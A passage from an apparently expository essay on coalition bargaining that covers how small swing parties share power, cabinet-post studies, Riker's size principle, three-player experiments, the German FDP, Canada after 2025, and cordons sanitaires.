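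C's share falls more steeply if the blocs refuse to join each other. C alone would have had a veto, but A can now choose between C and D. The winning coalitions are A with C, A with D, and B with both, which is the same game as the house with 38, 25, 25 and 12 seats. C and D correspond to the parties with 25 seats and get 4/14 of the prize each, so C's share has fallen from the entire prize to 0.29 of it. B, despite its 48 votes, corresponds to the party with 12 seats and gets 1/14. C and D could restore the veto by merging. If the blocs are willing to join each other, however, merging would cut the small parties' combined expected share from 2/5 to 1/3.

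Impatience lowers a partner's price because a party that turns down an offer has to wait for the next one. Ansolabehere and colleagues add that risk aversion also lowers it, since a cautious party will accept a small certain share rather than risk getting nothing. If all three parties in the assembly are equally likely to propose, and the prize loses 10 percent of its value with each round of delay, C's price as a partner falls only from 0.33 to 0.30.

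The fall is much larger if C rarely proposes. Suppose each party's chance of proposing equals its share of the 99 votes, so that C proposes about once in 50 rounds. Solving Montero's equations then gives the following prices when a bloc approaches C.

| Value lost per round of delay | C's price if any two parties can join | C's price if the blocs never join each other |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.33 | 1 |
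| 1 percent | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 5 percent | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 percent | 0.09 | 0.09 |

C can refuse an offer, but the next one will almost certainly also come from a bloc and be just as low, so C only loses time by refusing. At losses of 5 or 10 percent, C's veto adds nothing to its share, because both blocs always choose C anyway as the partner that accepts less. If C had an equal chance of proposing and the blocs never joined each other, it would still get 0.66 at a 10 percent loss. A deciding vote therefore does little for a party that can only accept or reject others' offers, unless it can wait without losing much. The calculation assumes that C can't commit in advance to refusing low offers, and a party with a reputation for stubbornness might do better.

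A swing player's price also falls when nobody can enforce the promises made to it. It often gives its help first and is paid later, when the winner no longer needs it. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) models people who keep their word but find it hard to resist temptation. Two players agree on how each will act in a game, with no material penalty for breaking the agreement. The paper adapts both splitting the difference and the outside option principle to this setting, in two ways each, and compares the four models in an experiment. The model that clearly performed best was a version of the outside option principle in which temptation limits the deals people can make.

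The more a winner owes a swing player, the more it gains by not paying. If breaking a promise would lose the winner only 0.2 of the prize, through damage to its reputation or future cooperation, a purely self-interested winner would pay at most 0.2, even to a party whose help decided the contest. A contender that pays in advance risks the swing player taking the money and then helping the other side. Payment in stages, with some help before each instalment, reduces the amount either side can gain by cheating at any one time. In a parliament, cabinet posts partly solve the problem, because a party receives them at the start and can usually still bring down the government if its partner breaks the rest of the deal.

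## What small deciding parties have received in practice

Bargaining theory's predictions for the party with 2 votes in the assembly of 99 range from a twenty-fifth of the prize to all of it. Coalition governments offer the best record for checking these predictions, because ministries are easy to count and several hundred coalitions have divided them up since 1945. A small party that decides who governs also has good reason to ask for more than its size would justify.

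### Ministries and seats

In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found that each governing party's share of the ministries was nearly proportional to its share of the coalition's seats in parliament. So many later studies found the same pattern that political scientists often call it Gamson's law.

Small parties do somewhat better than the rule predicts. When Ansolabehere and colleagues ran this comparison on their own data, a junior partner received about 8 percent of the posts plus 0.79 points for each percentage point of the coalition's seats. A party with 2 of a coalition's 51 seats would get about 11 percent of the posts, nearly three times its proportional share. In a cabinet of 15, the average size, that is fewer than two ministries. Part of the bonus probably arises because a partner can hardly receive less than one ministry.

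Ministries also differ in value. Party leaders surveyed by Michael Laver and Ben Hunt ranked the post of prime minister far above the rest, usually followed by finance and foreign affairs. Paul Warwick and James Druckman used these rankings to weight each post by importance. Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues, in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, quote their 2006 conclusion that parties receive posts, "in both number and value", in very close proportion to their seats. *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (Bucur 2016) also reports that small and large parties alike tend to get their fair share when posts are weighted by importance. Some of the extra ministries that small parties receive may therefore be minor ones.

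### Seats or voting weight

All of this work measured a party's strength by its seats. Ansolabehere and colleagues instead used the voting weights they had calculated from the possible coalitions in 240 parliaments, and estimated the equation

$$\text{share of posts} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 \frac{w}{W}$$

Here $w$ is the party's voting weight and $W$ is the total weight in parliament. $F$ is 1 for the formateur, the party that leads the talks and forms the government, and 0 for its partners. The slope $\beta_2$ measures how much more a party receives as its voting weight rises, and should be about 1 in the Baron–Ferejohn model and about 2 in demand bargaining.

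| | All posts equal | Prime minister counts as three posts |
|---|---|---|
| Price of voting weight ($\beta_2$) | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Formateur's bonus ($\beta_1$) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Constant ($\beta_0$) | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A coalition party's share of cabinet posts rises with its share of voting weight at a rate close to the Baron–Ferejohn prediction and far from 2. The formateur's bonus is worth about two extra ministries in an average cabinet, but the model predicts a bonus of about 0.45 of all posts, three times as large. Coalition parties also receive about one ministry regardless of their voting weight, although the theories predict no such fixed amount. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that parties may follow a norm of giving every partner at least one post.

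The 36 parliaments with three equally weighted parties seem to be the best evidence for the model. Formateurs there took 63 percent of the posts on average, against the 67 percent that the model predicts. The smallest party, which had 12 percent of the seats on average, formed the government only once, while the largest did so 26 times. A small swing party can therefore expect a partner's share of the posts, because it is almost never the formateur.

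Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu, in *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, dispute that leading coalition talks earns a party extra posts. They plotted each party's share of posts in three-party parliaments against its share of the coalition's seats, and the points clustered around the line where the two are equal. Formateurs received more because they were larger, and partners of the same size received about the same whether or not they had led the talks.

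Laver and colleagues also found a flaw in how the data identified the formateur. In 249 of 250 cases, the formateur was the party that got the post of prime minister, and Warwick, who had supplied the data, confirmed that this was the default criterion. The equation therefore partly used the premiership to predict itself. When they took that post out of the count, the formateur's bonus fell from 0.15 to 0.08, and then to zero once they also included seats. Each extra percentage point of seats in parliament was then associated with about one more percentage point of posts, while the effect of voting weight was too small to distinguish from zero.

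Leaving out the premiership is a harsh correction, since it is the most valuable post and a large part of the formateur's gain. But the division of the other posts matters most to a small party, and the evidence favours seat share as the predictor of that division.

Cutler and colleagues then studied which parties get into government at all, which the earlier studies had left out. They used data on 16 countries since 1945 and included the parties that received no posts. Voting weight predicted which parties entered the cabinet better than seats did, but seats better predicted how many posts each of those parties received.

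Estimates by Cutler and colleagues suggest that a party with 4 percent of the seats would be in government about half the time if it had a third of the voting weight, but only about one time in seven if it was a dummy. Once in government, a party with a third of the weight would get about 18 percent of the posts if it had 4 percent of the seats, and about 67 percent if it had 44 percent. Cutler and colleagues say that voting weight has no effect on the division of posts, which is slightly too strong, since it slightly increases a party's share in their estimates for all cabinets. When eight or more parties are pivotal, voting weight no longer predicts entry into government as well as seats do, perhaps because politicians can no longer work out who is indispensable.

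Researchers have offered several reasons why a party that could demand more ministries settles for a share proportional to its seats. Anna Bassi argues that a deal has to satisfy all of a party's legislators, not only its leader, and a large party's members would resent giving half the ministries to a tiny partner. Royce Carroll and Gary Cox point to pre-election pacts, in which the promise of proportional shares gives each partner a reason to win as many seats as it can. Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Indridi Indridason think proportionality is an obvious rule that removes one of the many things negotiators have to argue about. These explanations are compatible, and they all suggest that a swing party might do better by asking for something other than ministries.

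### When a partner can still bring down the government

What a partner receives may also depend on what it can do after the government has formed. In a draft paper, *Portfolio Allocation in Parliamentary Governments*, Rasch, Forum and Bucur studied 569 coalitions in 30 countries from 1945 to 2014. Because ministries can't be divided, they used the Sainte-Laguë method, a standard way of turning vote shares into whole seats, to calculate how many posts each party would get under the fairest possible division. Formateurs received fewer posts than that about 45 percent of the time and more about 20 percent of the time. Their partners received more 35 percent of the time and fewer 19 percent of the time.

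Partners did best where parliament could remove a government easily. In Denmark, where a simple majority of those voting can remove a government, the average formateur supplied 67 percent of the coalition's seats and received 58 percent of the posts, while the average partner supplied about 20 percent of the seats and received more than 26 percent of the posts. In Belgium, before a 1993 reform made governments harder to remove, formateurs supplied 47 percent of the seats and received 40 percent of the posts. Afterwards they supplied 27 percent of the seats and received 29 percent of the posts.

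Rasch and colleagues argue that a formateur gives its partners more than their share to keep them from leaving, and has less need to do so when their departure can't easily bring the government down. The evidence is thin, however, because few countries have changed their rules. Strong rules for forming and removing governments also reduced the small-party bias by only about 4 percent.

### Influence over policy

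Coalition parties bargain over policy as well as ministries. Cutler and colleagues note that party leaders usually spend most of the talks, which average 86 days after a Dutch election, on a joint policy programme and turn to ministries at the end. A deciding party may therefore receive most of its concessions on policy.

Albarello (2023), in *Coalition policy in multiparty governments*, tested this on 107 coalitions in nine Western European countries between 1945 and 1998. The study placed each party's election manifesto and each government's declaration on a left–right scale by counting left-wing and right-wing statements. It then treated the government's position as a weighted average of its members' positions and estimated the weights with the formula

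$$\text{party's weight} = \frac{(\text{its seat share})^{\beta}}{\text{sum of } (\text{seat share})^{\beta} \text{ over the coalition}}$$

Influence is proportional to seats if the exponent $\beta$ is 1 and equal across partners if it is 0. The estimate was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so it differs significantly from 1 but not from 0. In a coalition of parties with 49 and 2 seats, an exponent of 0.13 gives the small party about 40 percent of the influence over policy. Even at the top of the usual margin of error, it would have about 19 percent, compared with its 4 percent of the coalition's seats.

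This is the best evidence that small parties gain far more influence than their size would suggest, but seats explain little of the variation in government positions in this model, and a declaration records what a government intends, not what it does. Albarello also looked at which election pledges governments carried out and again rejected the hypothesis that influence is proportional to seats, though the sample had only 32 parties. Leading the government seems to matter a great deal. In one example with two equal partners, one at the centre of parliament and the other to its left, the central party's weight rises from 0.21 to 0.86 if it takes over as formateur. A small party near the centre gains some influence from its position, but a large partner that leads the government can easily outweigh it.

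Some small parties vote for a government without taking ministries. Albarello found no evidence that these parties influence policy, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they have as much influence as a governing party of the same size.

### Laboratory tests

Other factors always vary between parliaments, so researchers have also studied bargaining in laboratories. *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) describes an experiment in which groups of three divided $30 by majority vote under Baron–Ferejohn rules. Each person controlled 33 votes in some sessions, while in others two people had 45 votes each and the third had 9. Any two players could form a majority in both cases, so only the nominal votes differed. Each session had ten rounds with new groups in each, subjects were paid for one round drawn at random, and some returned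 for a second session.

In two-player coalitions, proposers with 33 votes kept about 55 percent of the money, and proposers with 45 votes kept about the same share. The 45-vote proposers gave roughly equal shares to partners with 9 votes and partners with 45, so the player with the fewest votes could expect almost half the money when chosen as a partner. Gamson's rule, applied to seats, predicts that a player with 45 votes will always choose the 9-vote player and keep 83 percent. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts that the proposer will keep 67 percent whoever the partner is.

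Among experienced subjects, the 9-vote player was also in the winning coalition as a partner more often than the 45-vote players were, 77 percent of the time compared with 47 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because some coalitions included everyone. Gamson's rule predicts that proposers with 45 votes will never choose each other.

Extra votes that added no bargaining power thus made little difference to the division, which supports the bargaining theories. However, the Baron–Ferejohn model greatly overstated the proposer's advantage. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) explain in an earlier paper on this experiment, *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, that partners refused the small shares the model predicts they will accept.

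The experiment also casts some doubt on the cabinet studies. When Fréchette and colleagues ran the usual regressions on their laboratory data, the results looked much like those from real governments, even though the subjects weren't following Gamson's rule. The resemblance disappeared only when they accounted for which partners a proposer should choose under the rule. A linear relationship between seats and posts is weaker evidence about how parties bargain than it appears.

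Later work tested whether people mistake nominal votes for real power, an error called power illusion. A conference paper by Maaser, Traub and Paetzel (2017), *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, reported strong evidence of it in a Baron–Ferejohn game. The journal version, by Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019), used groups of five and found that the initial effects of nominal votes became small or disappeared as subjects gained experience. A swing player may therefore get less than its leverage would justify, at least at first, if its rival is new to this kind of bargaining.

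Party leaders are practised negotiators, so inexperience can't explain why parties in parliament share posts in proportion to their seats. The more likely reason is that a party leader, unlike a laboratory player, answers to others. The leader of a party with 45 seats has 44 colleagues who also want posts, as Bassi's argument suggests, and has to face the voters again.

### The German Free Democrats

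The Free Democratic Party (FDP), a small liberal party in West Germany, is the classic example of a swing player. From 1961 to 1983, it was the only party in parliament besides the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD). Neither large party won a majority of seats in that period, so the FDP could usually put either in power. The table gives seats after each election, leaving out West Berlin's deputies, who didn't have full voting rights, and counts the chancellor as a cabinet member.

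| Election | CDU/CSU | SPD | FDP | FDP's partner | FDP's share of the coalition's seats | FDP's cabinet posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 242 | 224 | 30 | SPD | 12% | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| 1972 | 225 | 230 | 41 | SPD | 15% | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| 1976 | 243 | 214 | 39 | SPD | 15% | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 1980 | 226 | 218 | 53 | SPD | 20% | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| 1983 | 244 | 193 | 34 | CDU/CSU | 12% | 3 of 17 (18%) |

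The FDP's Shapley–Shubik index was 1/3 after each of the first four elections. The party's share of cabinet posts always exceeded its share of the coalition's seats, by roughly one or two ministries, but never reached a third. It also received unusually good posts, holding the foreign ministry in all five cabinets, the interior ministry in the first four and the economics ministry from 1972.

West Germany's FDP won large concessions on policy and personnel. In 1961 it joined the CDU/CSU in government only after Chancellor Konrad Adenauer agreed to step down before the next election, and he left office in 1963. In the 1970s its coalition partner, the SPD, wanted employees to have as much power as shareholders on the boards of large companies. The 1976 law gave employees half the seats, but the FDP secured a casting vote for the chair, who normally represents the shareholders.

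The FDP gained less by changing sides. In 1982 it left its coalition with the SPD and helped make the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl chancellor. It had four ministers both before and after the switch. At the election the following March it lost 19 of its 53 seats, and the Greens entered parliament with 27. The CDU/CSU was now only six seats short of a majority and could have reached it with any other party, so the FDP's index fell to 1/6.

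The FDP's position also depended on the large parties refusing to govern together. They governed together from 1966 to 1969, when the FDP received nothing, and again after the 2005 election. That year the CDU/CSU won 226 of the 614 seats and the SPD 222, so the FDP's 61 couldn't give either of them a majority. Both had ruled out governing with the Left Party, which had 54 seats, so each needed both the FDP and the Greens to govern without the other. According to the news digest quoted by Laver and colleagues, the CDU/CSU's talks with the Greens quickly failed, and the FDP refused to join the SPD and the Greens. The two large parties, only four seats apart, then governed together, and the FDP again received no ministries.

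### Canada after the 2025 election

In April 2025 Canada's Liberals won 169 of the 343 seats in the House of Commons, three short of a majority. The Conservatives won 144, the Bloc Québécois 22, the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) 7 and the Greens 1. The Liberals could pass a bill with the support of the Conservatives, the Bloc or the NDP, and those three parties could outvote the Liberals only by acting together. The NDP, with 2 percent of the seats, therefore had a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6, the same as the Conservatives, while the Greens had an index of zero.

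The NDP got very little for this. It had fallen below the 12 seats needed for official party status, which brings funding and speaking time, and it unsuccessfully asked the government to relax the rule. That November, the Liberal government could have fallen in a vote on its budget. The NDP opposed the budget but didn't want another election, so two of its members abstained, and the budget passed by 170 votes to 168. The party had a poor outside option because bringing down the government would have risked its last seven seats.

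A Conservative member had also joined the Liberals two weeks earlier, and two other Conservatives didn't vote. Elizabeth May, the only Green member, voted for the budget after Carney told the House that Canada would meet its commitments under the Paris climate agreement. If she had voted against it, the Speaker would have had to break a tie, so a party with an index of zero in April had some leverage by November. In return for her vote, she received a public statement that nobody could enforce. Ten days later, Carney signed an agreement with Alberta that supported a new oil pipeline to the Pacific and suspended federal clean-electricity rules in the province.

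## Why a rival recruits the smallest ally that is enough

A small party gets cabinet posts only if a larger one wants it as a partner. According to Riker's size principle, the larger party should prefer an ally just strong enough to secure victory, because a stronger one would leave it less of the prize. If Riker was right, being small is an advantage for any party that can still decide the result.

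### Riker's argument

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions*, Riker claimed that only coalitions just large enough to win will form in contests that meet four conditions. The prize is fixed, so whatever the winners gain, the losers lose. The players are rational, which for Riker meant that they want to win and prefer a larger payoff to a smaller one. They have full information, and they can attract partners with side payments such as money, jobs or promises about policy. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, quotes his looser version for real politics, in which people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

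A five-player game that his critics later used illustrates the reasoning. Any three players can win. A coalition of three takes 30 from the other two, so each winner gains 10 and each loser loses 15. A coalition of four takes 20 from the one remaining player, so each member gains 5. All five together gain nothing, because there is nobody to take from. Any three members of the coalition of four could therefore double their gains by expelling the fourth.

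Riker's best-known illustration is the American presidential election that the House of Representatives decided in 1825. Each of the 24 states had one vote, and 13 were needed to win. In his account, John Quincy Adams came to have 9 states, Andrew Jackson 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay 4 each. Clay could no longer be a candidate. An alliance with Jackson would have had only 11 states, but one with Adams had exactly 13. Clay joined Adams, who became president and made him Secretary of State. Riker claimed only that Clay acted as if he had worked this out from a theory.

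Riker chose his own historical cases, so they are weak evidence. Damiani points out a deeper problem with testing the principle, which is that a defender can always say the leaders of a larger-than-necessary coalition had poor information. Riker's answer was to check whether leaders who plainly know they have too many supporters try to shed some. He thought Jackson did this after taking office in 1829 at the head of a party to which nearly everyone claimed to belong.

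Riker himself also attributed larger coalitions to poor information. He imagined 101 voters, with two loyal blocs of 48 and five independents, so that each bloc needs three independents to reach 51. Neither bloc knows which offers the independents will accept. Suppose each accepts with probability 0.8. A bloc that makes three offers wins all three votes only 51 percent of the time. With four offers it gets at least three votes 82 percent of the time, and with five offers 94 percent. A bloc that makes five offers will often end up with 52 or 53 votes, more than it needs. Damiani objects that Riker never explains why the bloc wouldn't make a better offer to just three independents. With either method, the bloc gives up more than it would with full information, and which method gives up less depends on how much a better offer improves the odds.

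### Can an unneeded member pay to stay?

The political scientist Robert Butterworth used the five-player game in 1971 to argue that a coalition needn't expel anyone. The fourth member of a coalition of four would go from gaining 5 to losing 15 if the other three expelled it. It could offer each of them 6 to let it stay. They would then gain 11 each instead of the 10 they would get by expelling it, and the fourth member would lose 13 instead of 15.

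Riker replied that this pays three players 33, when the rules make a coalition of three worth only 30. The reply isn't convincing, because the extra 3 comes from the fourth member, who pays it willingly. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, describes a better answer from an unpublished 1975 paper by Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith, who required every group within a coalition to receive at least what it could win by itself. The fourth member and two of its partners together have only 9 (11 + 11 − 13), but they could take 30 by expelling the remaining partner, so the bribe doesn't make the coalition of four stable.

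The coalition of three can be broken up too. The two players it excludes, who lose 15 each, could offer one of the winners 12 and keep 9 apiece. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, analyzed Butterworth's game and concluded that coalitions tend to shrink to the minimum but don't stay there. Riker's principle therefore still predicts how many allies a winner will have, but it is much less informative about who they will be or how long they will stay.

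### Votes of 48, 37 and 15

Under Gamson's rule of proportional sharing, each party should want the smallest partner that gives it a majority. The table gives each party's share of the prize when the votes are 48, 37 and 15 and the quota is 51.

| | With the 48 party | With the 37 party | With the 15 party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 48 party keeps | – | 56% | 76% |
| The 37 party keeps | 44% | – | 71% |
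| The 15 party keeps | 24% | 29% | – |

Both larger parties prefer to ally with the 15-vote party, which prefers the 37-vote party. The two smallest parties therefore form a coalition with 52 votes, and the largest party gets nothing.

All three pairs in this example are minimal winning coalitions. Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions*, cite a theorem that limits how many such coalitions there can be. The limit is 3 with three players, 10 with five and 35 with seven, so predicting only that a minimal coalition will form can leave many candidates. Predicting the one with the fewest votes is much more precise, but it depends on proportional sharing. Any two of the three parties here can win, so all three have equal voting power. If partners instead divide the prize according to voting power, each pair splits it equally and nobody has a reason to prefer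 the smallest pair.

The two weakest parties stay together only if the 48 party can't or won't depart from proportional shares. Otherwise, it could offer the 15 party 40 percent and still keep 60 percent.

In the assembly of 99, with votes of 49, 48 and 2, suppose that allies share the prize in proportion to their votes. Each large bloc would keep about 96 percent of the prize with the small party but only about half with the other large bloc, so both have a strong reason to want the small party. Because the large blocs are nearly equal in size, the small party would get almost the same share from either, 4.0 percent from the smaller and 3.9 percent from the larger. Its choice would probably depend on policy or personal trust.

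### Three players in the laboratory

The sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of three-person groups in 1956. He assumed that people want to control others, so they prefer weaker partners. If the players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the middle player wants to join the weakest. The weakest will be the junior partner in any pair, so it has no preference. Caplow therefore expected the weakest player to win by joining one of the other two. Gamson predicted more narrowly in 1961 that the two weakest players would join, because each seeks the largest proportional share.

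W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in 1957 with a board game in which each player's strength multiplied the throw of a die. In *Uelative Conflict* (1970), a thesis on three-person duels, Cole compares their results with his own and with those of a 1966 experiment by Jerome Chertkoff. The table counts the alliances in games where any two players could beat the third. Allies had to divide the prize in proportion to their strength in one version of Cole's game and equally in the other.

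| Experiment | Strongest and middle | Strongest and weakest | Middle and weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinacke and Arkoff | 9 | 20 | 59 |
| Chertkoff | 1 | 9 | 14 |
| Cole, proportional division required | 3 | 3 | 147 |
| Cole, equal division required | 42 | 28 | 75 |

In the two earlier experiments, where players bargained over the division, 65 percent of alliances were between the two weakest players. This fits Gamson better than Caplow, who gave no reason to choose the middle player over the strongest. When proportional division was compulsory, the figure rose to 96 percent. The incentive in the 48–37–15 example clearly works when the rule is certain, but players who are free to bargain seem to expect proportional shares only some of the time.

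Equal division should have removed any preference, yet 52 percent of alliances were still between the two weakest players. Cole suggests that players picked partners whose numbers were close to their own. In a game with strengths of 7, 6 and 5, the pairs 7–6 and 6–5 would seem more natural than 7–5. That would also explain why the strongest player allied with the middle one more often than with the weakest. Some of the apparent support for Gamson in other experiments may likewise come from how the players were numbered.

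Players also don't always see that a weak partner is better. In a thesis by Preston, players raced tokens with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 along a track, and those who joined the weaker of their two opponents scored higher. But most players began by choosing the stronger one. Competitive players kept doing so, while cooperative players gradually moved towards the weaker. Kline, who reviewed the research in another thesis, found that in some studies the two weakest players united, while in others all three pairs formed equally often and split the reward equally. He argued that flaws in the experiments, including unequal status among the players, could have produced both results.

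### Cabinets of the wrong size

Government formation offers a test of the principle among experienced negotiators. In *Multiparty Government* (1990), Michael Laver and Norman Schofield counted the types of government that formed in twelve European countries between 1945 and 1987. In the roughly 200 cases where no party had a majority, about two in five governments were minimal winning coalitions. Slightly fewer were undersized, meaning the governing parties held less than half the seats, and about a quarter were oversized, with at least one party more than they needed.

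On this evidence the size principle fails more often than it succeeds, though it does better than chance. Five parties can combine in 31 ways, and at most 10 of those are minimal winning coalitions. Undersized cabinets are the more awkward exception, since under the principle a losing coalition gets nothing. They can survive because a government needs only enough votes to avoid defeat, and other parties may supply those votes without taking ministries. If a supporting party counts as part of the coalition, some undersized cabinets become minimal, but the principle then no longer predicts who shares the posts.

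In *Government Formation in Parliamentary Democracies* (2001), Lanny Martin and Randolph Stevenson tested size alongside other explanations. They listed every combination of parties that could have formed a government on 220 occasions in 14 countries, and estimated what made some combinations more likely than others. Minimal winning coalitions were more likely than their numbers alone would suggest, and minority governments were less likely. Combinations were also more likely if they included the largest party or the party in the middle of the political spectrum, or if their members were ideologically close. The largest party's advantage is hard to reconcile with the 48–37–15 example, in which that party is left out.

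Coalition size can explain some of the choices of the West German Free Democrats (FDP), but not all of them. After the elections of 1969, 1976 and 1980, the FDP formed the smallest possible majority by joining the Social Democrats, the smaller of the two large parties. In 1972 the Social Democrats were the larger party, so a majority with the Christian Democrats would have been smaller, but the FDP stayed with the Social Democrats. In 1982 it left a coalition with 271 seats for one with 279. The seats in parliament hadn't changed since the election, so size can't explain the switch. The two partners' disagreement over economic policy is a much better explanation.

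One can defend Riker by counting policy concessions as well as seats. A party with distant views demands larger concessions, so a larger party that wants less may be the better partner. This is sensible, but analysts have to measure how much each concession matters separately, because if they infer it from the coalition that formed, they can explain any outcome. *Decision Costs in Coalition Formation* goes further and lists eight burdens, including the time and persuasion needed to win a partner over. A party that agrees immediately may be a better ally than a smaller one that needs three months of talks.

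### Allies in war

Riker applied his principle to wartime alliances too, and ended his book with the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Richard Fagen, reviewing it in 1963, thought that the assumption of a fixed prize suited legislatures better than international politics. Martin Shubik, who had refereed the manuscript, thought that much of the argument would survive without it. A more serious difficulty is that war has no quota by which a rival could judge whether an ally is enough.

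Suppose 48, 37 and 15 are military strengths instead of votes, two of the three groups will combine against the other, and the winners divide the prize in proportion to strength. In the simple ratio form, the 48 group and the 15 group together win 63 percent of the time. The 48 group then takes 48/63 of the prize, so it expects 48 percent overall. With the 37 group as its ally, it wins more often but takes a smaller share, and again expects 48 percent. Every group expects its own share of the total strength whoever it joins, so the size principle gives it no basis for choosing an ally.

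With an exponent of 4, strength is more decisive and the choice of ally matters. Each row below gives the expected share of the prize for all three groups, including the one that fights alone.

| Alliance | Its chance of winning | 48 group | 37 group | 15 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 with 37 | 99.9% | 56% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 48 with 15 | 89% | 68% | 11% | 21% |
| 37 with 15 | 58% | 42% | 41% | 17% |

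The 48 group and the 15 group are now each other's best partners. Together, the 37 and 15 groups would have only a slight advantage over the 48 group, so the 15 group does better by joining the 48 group and taking a smaller share of a likely victory. The 15 group prefers the 37 group only if the exponent is above about 19, at which point the war works almost like a majority vote. The size principle therefore still explains why the strongest side wants a weak ally, but it no longer explains why the weak unite against the strong.

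Fotini Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) gives the fullest evidence that armed groups behave somewhat as Riker expected. She studied wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia closely and compared 53 civil wars with more than two sides. She argues that groups want to be on the winning side while keeping as large a share of power within it as they can. Shared religion or ethnicity does little to hold an alliance together, and leaders justify each new partner with a story about identity.

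In Bosnia, Muslims and Croats began the war of 1992–95 as allies against the Serbs, fought each other in 1993, and allied again in March 1994. In Afghanistan, the Uzbek commander Abdul Rashid Dostum helped Ahmad Shah Massoud take Kabul in 1992, then attacked him in January 1994 together with Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who had been an enemy of both. After the Taliban captured the city in 1996, Dostum and Massoud allied again. Identity hadn't changed, so it is hard to explain these reversals by it. They are weaker evidence that groups seek the *smallest* winning alliance, because nobody knew in advance how much strength would be enough, and anyone judging it afterwards is likely to be influenced by the result.

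In a civil war, there is also no one to enforce a promise about how to divide power. If the 37 and 15 groups defeat the 48, the 37 group can then turn on its partner and take everything. In Cole's experiment, in games where any pair could win, players formed 162 alliances when the rules guaranteed that allies would not have to fight each other, but 40 when an ally might attack its partner after they had eliminated the third player. A weak group can therefore have good reason to refuse the alliance that offers it the largest share, or to help a partner only enough to keep both stronger groups in the war.

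### When a rival should recruit more than it needs

A rival has the clearest reason to recruit more allies than it needs to win when its opponent can still make a counter-offer. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder explained why in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996). In a simple example, nine voters don't care about the result and will sell their votes, and five votes are needed to win. One side pays first. The other side sees those payments and will then spend up to 100 to reverse the outcome.

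If the first side buys only five votes, its opponent needs to win back one, so the first side must pay each of the five 100 to be safe, or 500 in total. If it buys six votes, the opponent has to win back two, so 50 for each is enough and the total falls to 300. Seven votes cost 233, eight cost 200 and all nine cost 180. The smallest majority costs the most because any one member can break it by leaving.

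The calculation starts from Riker's assumption that players want the most for the least, but leads to the opposite conclusion. It applies when votes are for sale until the last moment, the opponent has money left and extra supporters are available. A party leader whose members vote as a bloc under a signed agreement is less likely to lose votes this way, so a partner with a few seats is enough. A leader who expects rebels, or a general who doesn't know the enemy's strength, has reason to recruit more support than the minimum.

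A swing player receives less when a rival recruits extra allies as insurance. In the example, each voter receives 100 when the rival recruits the smallest majority of five, but only 20 when it recruits all nine. If two blocs of 49 and 48 votes won't deal with each other and the only other party has 2 votes, neither bloc can insure itself this way, because there is nobody else to recruit.

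## Parties that could decide the outcome but are refused as partners

The party with 2 votes in the assembly of 99 can win concessions only because each bloc fears that it will join the other. A cordon sanitaire removes that fear, because both blocs promise never to govern or vote with the party. The arrangement works like a cartel of buyers, since each bloc gives up a possible victory on condition that its rival does the same.

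If neither bloc has a majority and both refuse to work with the pivotal party, they have to govern together or let one of them lead a minority government. A cordon is therefore hardest on the blocs when they are nearly level, which is when the refused party would otherwise have the most leverage.

### The Belgian agreement

The political use of the term "cordon sanitaire" comes mainly from Belgium. The Vlaams Blok, a far-right party that wanted independence for Flanders and an end to immigration, won nearly 18 percent of the vote in Antwerp's 1988 local election. In May 1989 the leaders of the other five Flemish parties signed a protocol promising to make no political agreements with it. Some withdrew within weeks, but the parties resumed their refusal after the Blok's gains in the 1991 national election.

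By 2004, refusing to govern with the Vlaams Blok left the other parties without a two-list majority. In that year's Flemish election, the Christian Democrats' list won 35 of the 124 seats, the Vlaams Blok 32, the Liberals' and Socialists' lists 25 each, the Greens 6 and a French-speaking list 1. A majority took 63 seats, and the only two lists that could reach it together were the Christian Democrats' and the Vlaams Blok's, with 67. The Christian Democrats instead governed with the Liberals and the Socialists, and had to share the posts among three lists.

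A cordon in effect raises the quota. If the refused party holds a share $x$ of the seats, the others must find their majority among the seats that remain, so they need this fraction of them:

$$\frac{1}{2(1-x)}$$

To form a majority without the refused party, the other parties need 56 percent of their combined seats when it has a tenth of all seats, 67 percent when it has a quarter and 75 percent when it has a third. In Flanders in 2004, the other lists needed 63 of their 92 seats, or 68 percent.

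### Why parties keep to it

Supporters of a cordon believe that isolating extremists protects democratic institutions, as Turnbull-Dugarte (2024) explains in *Public support for the cordon sanitaire*. Party leaders also have more selfish reasons to keep to it, most directly fear of their own voters. Turnbull-Dugarte suggests that voters' attitudes to excluding Vox, a far-right party that has shared power in several Spanish regions, may help explain how quickly it became a normal partner.

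Parties also refuse a partner for fear of making it respectable. *Mainstream sellouts*, an article on how working with the radical right changes voters' views of mainstream parties, reviews mixed evidence on whether inclusion might moderate a party. Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug found in 2007 that voters were more likely to see a radical-right party as having moderated where there was no cordon, meaning a refusal by other parties to work with it. Tjitske Akkerman and Matthijs Rooduijn looked at the parties' policies and found no moderating effect. A party may therefore look more moderate without changing much, which is what defenders of a cordon worry about.

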